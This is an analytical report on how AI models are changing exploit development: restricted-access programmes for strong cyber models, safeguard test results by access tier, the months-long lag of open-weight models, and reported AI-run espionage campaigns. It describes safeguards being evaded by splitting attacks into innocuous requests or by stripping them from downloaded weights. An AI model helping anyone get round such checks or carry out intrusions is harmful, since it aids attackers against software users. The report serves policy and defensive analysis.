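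Both are ordinary server programs, as Ptacek would expect, but two cases are too few to establish a trend. VulnCheck also counted 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 that AI had found. That is 1.3%, about the usual rate for all vulnerabilities, so attackers showed no special interest in flaws found by AI. We can't tell from this count whether AI helped write the exploits, because it only records which flaws were attacked.

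Many criminals have little reason to write new exploits. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers still find plenty of victims using flaws that are several years old, and that no increase in zero-day use was visible by September. Criminals can also log in with stolen passwords. Ellis cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that attackers got in through exploits in 33% of the break-ins it investigated and through stolen passwords in 16%.

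The many serious vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", are the best sign that ordinary server software is under more pressure. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says they included flaws in PHP and in GitLab, a service for managing code. But a disclosure isn't an attack, and Lambert's best guess is that much of the activity came from people working to fix flaws. The shift Ptacek predicted makes economic sense, but the evidence so far mostly shows that skilled attackers already preferred easy targets.

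### Who may use the strongest models

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to everyone.

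Cheng and colleagues cite Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as a main reason for its restricted release. Epoch AI, an outside group, combined results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

#### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security staff. The new programme covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models, and removes some of the blocks that ordinary customers face. Todd describes three tiers:

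| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on a client's systems |
| Specialized Access | Verified organisations, reviewed with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids, telephone networks and aircraft controls |

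Anthropic tested the safeguards at three access levels on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. For the publicly available model, the safeguards blocked the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same number as with no safeguards.

The lowest tier is therefore useful for finding flaws but much less useful for demonstrating a whole attack. A criminal who took over a Red Team account, however, would have nearly the full ability of the model until Anthropic noticed. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data to watch for misuse, although it plans to offer an option without retention.

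OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, by April and limited its availability to prevent abuse.

#### The case for and against

Restricting access gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers can find them as easily. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser before the programme began. Releasing it immediately would have let attackers look for the same flaws while nearly all were still unfixed. Partners later said they had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high severity or critical. That total comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had fixed.

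The strongest argument against restriction is that it may slow down defenders without stopping attackers. The model XBOW used was publicly available, and Calif's FreeBSD exploit came from an older Claude model. Ptacek feared that rules on security research would burden defenders more than attackers, since criminals ignore rules. Anthropic's limits aren't laws, but they can burden a small security firm waiting for approval in the same way. In April, most small firms and individual researchers had no way to get access to Mythos Preview, a gap that Defense Access partly closes.

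Public models may still have filters. *ExploitGym* found with GPT-5.5 that filters can stop someone who simply asks for an attack, but that result is weak evidence about whether they would stop an expert who splits the work into requests that look harmless.

The balance depends mostly on who uses the delay. Google and Apple can fix a flaw and ship the update within weeks, so giving them early access removes real risk. A volunteer project that receives hundreds of reports in that time may still have most of the flaws unfixed when the restriction stops mattering.

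### Open models are half a year behind

The restriction stops mattering once anyone can download an equally capable model. Developers of downloadable models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which lets users run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. In October 2026, the best downloadable model on cybersecurity tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's analysis *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.

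The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure with different tests. In July it estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer published its weights in November, did about as well on three practice networks as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, though neither model completed the hardest network.

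Ptacek predicted in March that Chinese open models would match the best models of that time within nine months. On these tests, one took less than nine months to match a model released after his essay.

AISI's result doesn't show that Kimi can build a browser chain, because attacking a practice network takes many skills besides writing exploits. Lee provides more direct evidence, reporting that GLM 5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each exploit required only one click from the victim.

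McIntosh repeated his search for Windows flaws with open models. GLM found one of the flaws unaided, most of the others found it after a hint, and most built a small program to demonstrate it. He says local models needed a bit more help than the best closed ones but far less persuading. McIntosh has more than 15 years' experience and already knew there was a flaw to find, so someone without either advantage might have done much worse.

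#### What half a year is worth

Open models lag by six to seven months, so restricting access to a model can delay attackers but can't keep its capabilities from them for long. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so open models would be expected to reach its level in October or November. The lag is an average over many tests, so an open model may catch up sooner on some skills and later on others.

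Six months was enough for Google to fix the Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported, but not for most open-source maintainers to fix theirs. By early November, only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws were known to be fixed. Many of those reports were recent, but at that pace most of the known flaws would still be open at the end of a six-month lead.

The lag also limits what companies can control. AISI points out that nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. Anthropic can respond to an attack by closing a customer's account or adding a filter, but it can't do either for a model running on the attacker's own machine. These safeguards can therefore work only in the months before release, which is a reason to use those months for repairs.

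### What attackers are known to have done

Attackers have used AI, but mostly for tasks other than building exploits. In 2025 someone leaked the contents of a hacker's computer, and TrendAI concluded that its owner probably worked in China's interest. The hacker used AI services to translate code between programming languages, review code and find errors. The computer also held tools for attacking Ivanti devices, but TrendAI doesn't attribute those exploits to AI.

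Later cases involved agents that carried out attacks themselves. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and described as conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous agents against several government organisations in one Asian country.

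Neither account is evidence that an agent built a new exploit, because an agent can search a network, try stolen passwords and copy files using only known methods. The campaigns are still important because Heelan considered these tasks harder for agents, but they don't show whether attackers can obtain browser chains.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* that OpenAI's agents also exploited real flaws in 2026, including one in the Linux kernel.

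There is a clearer case of AI helping defenders. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. Ellis says Google's threat researchers separately judged that attackers were preparing to exploit the error, and calls this the first public case of an AI agent stopping an exploit before it was used.

None of these incidents is a documented attack using an AI-built full browser chain or an AI-built remote exploit against a TCP/IP stack. In its review of the zero-days used in 2025, Google Cloud predicted that attackers would use AI to speed up exploit development during 2026, but the known cases don't yet confirm this for the most difficult targets.

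#### Why the record may be incomplete

The most likely users of such a chain are also good at hiding. According to SANS, Google could attribute 42 of the zero-days it counted in 2025, including 15 to companies that sell surveillance tools, 12 to state-sponsored spies and 9 to criminals. Surveillance companies already employ people who could direct agents as XBOW's researcher did, and their customers want the break-ins to stay secret.

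Such attackers have reason to use a chain sparingly. Once defenders catch it, the vendor fixes the flaws, and the code may help investigators identify the attackers and recognise their methods elsewhere. Ellis therefore considers a discovered exploit worse than worthless to its owner. Attackers who could replace chains cheaply would have less reason to be careful, so a sudden rise in careless use of browser chains would be a sign that they had found a cheap way to make them.

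Investigators would also have trouble recognising an AI-built exploit. They can recover the code and identify the flaws it uses, but the code may not show whether a person or an AI wrote it. If someone had used XBOW's chain in an attack, investigators could easily have mistaken it for the work of a skilled human team.
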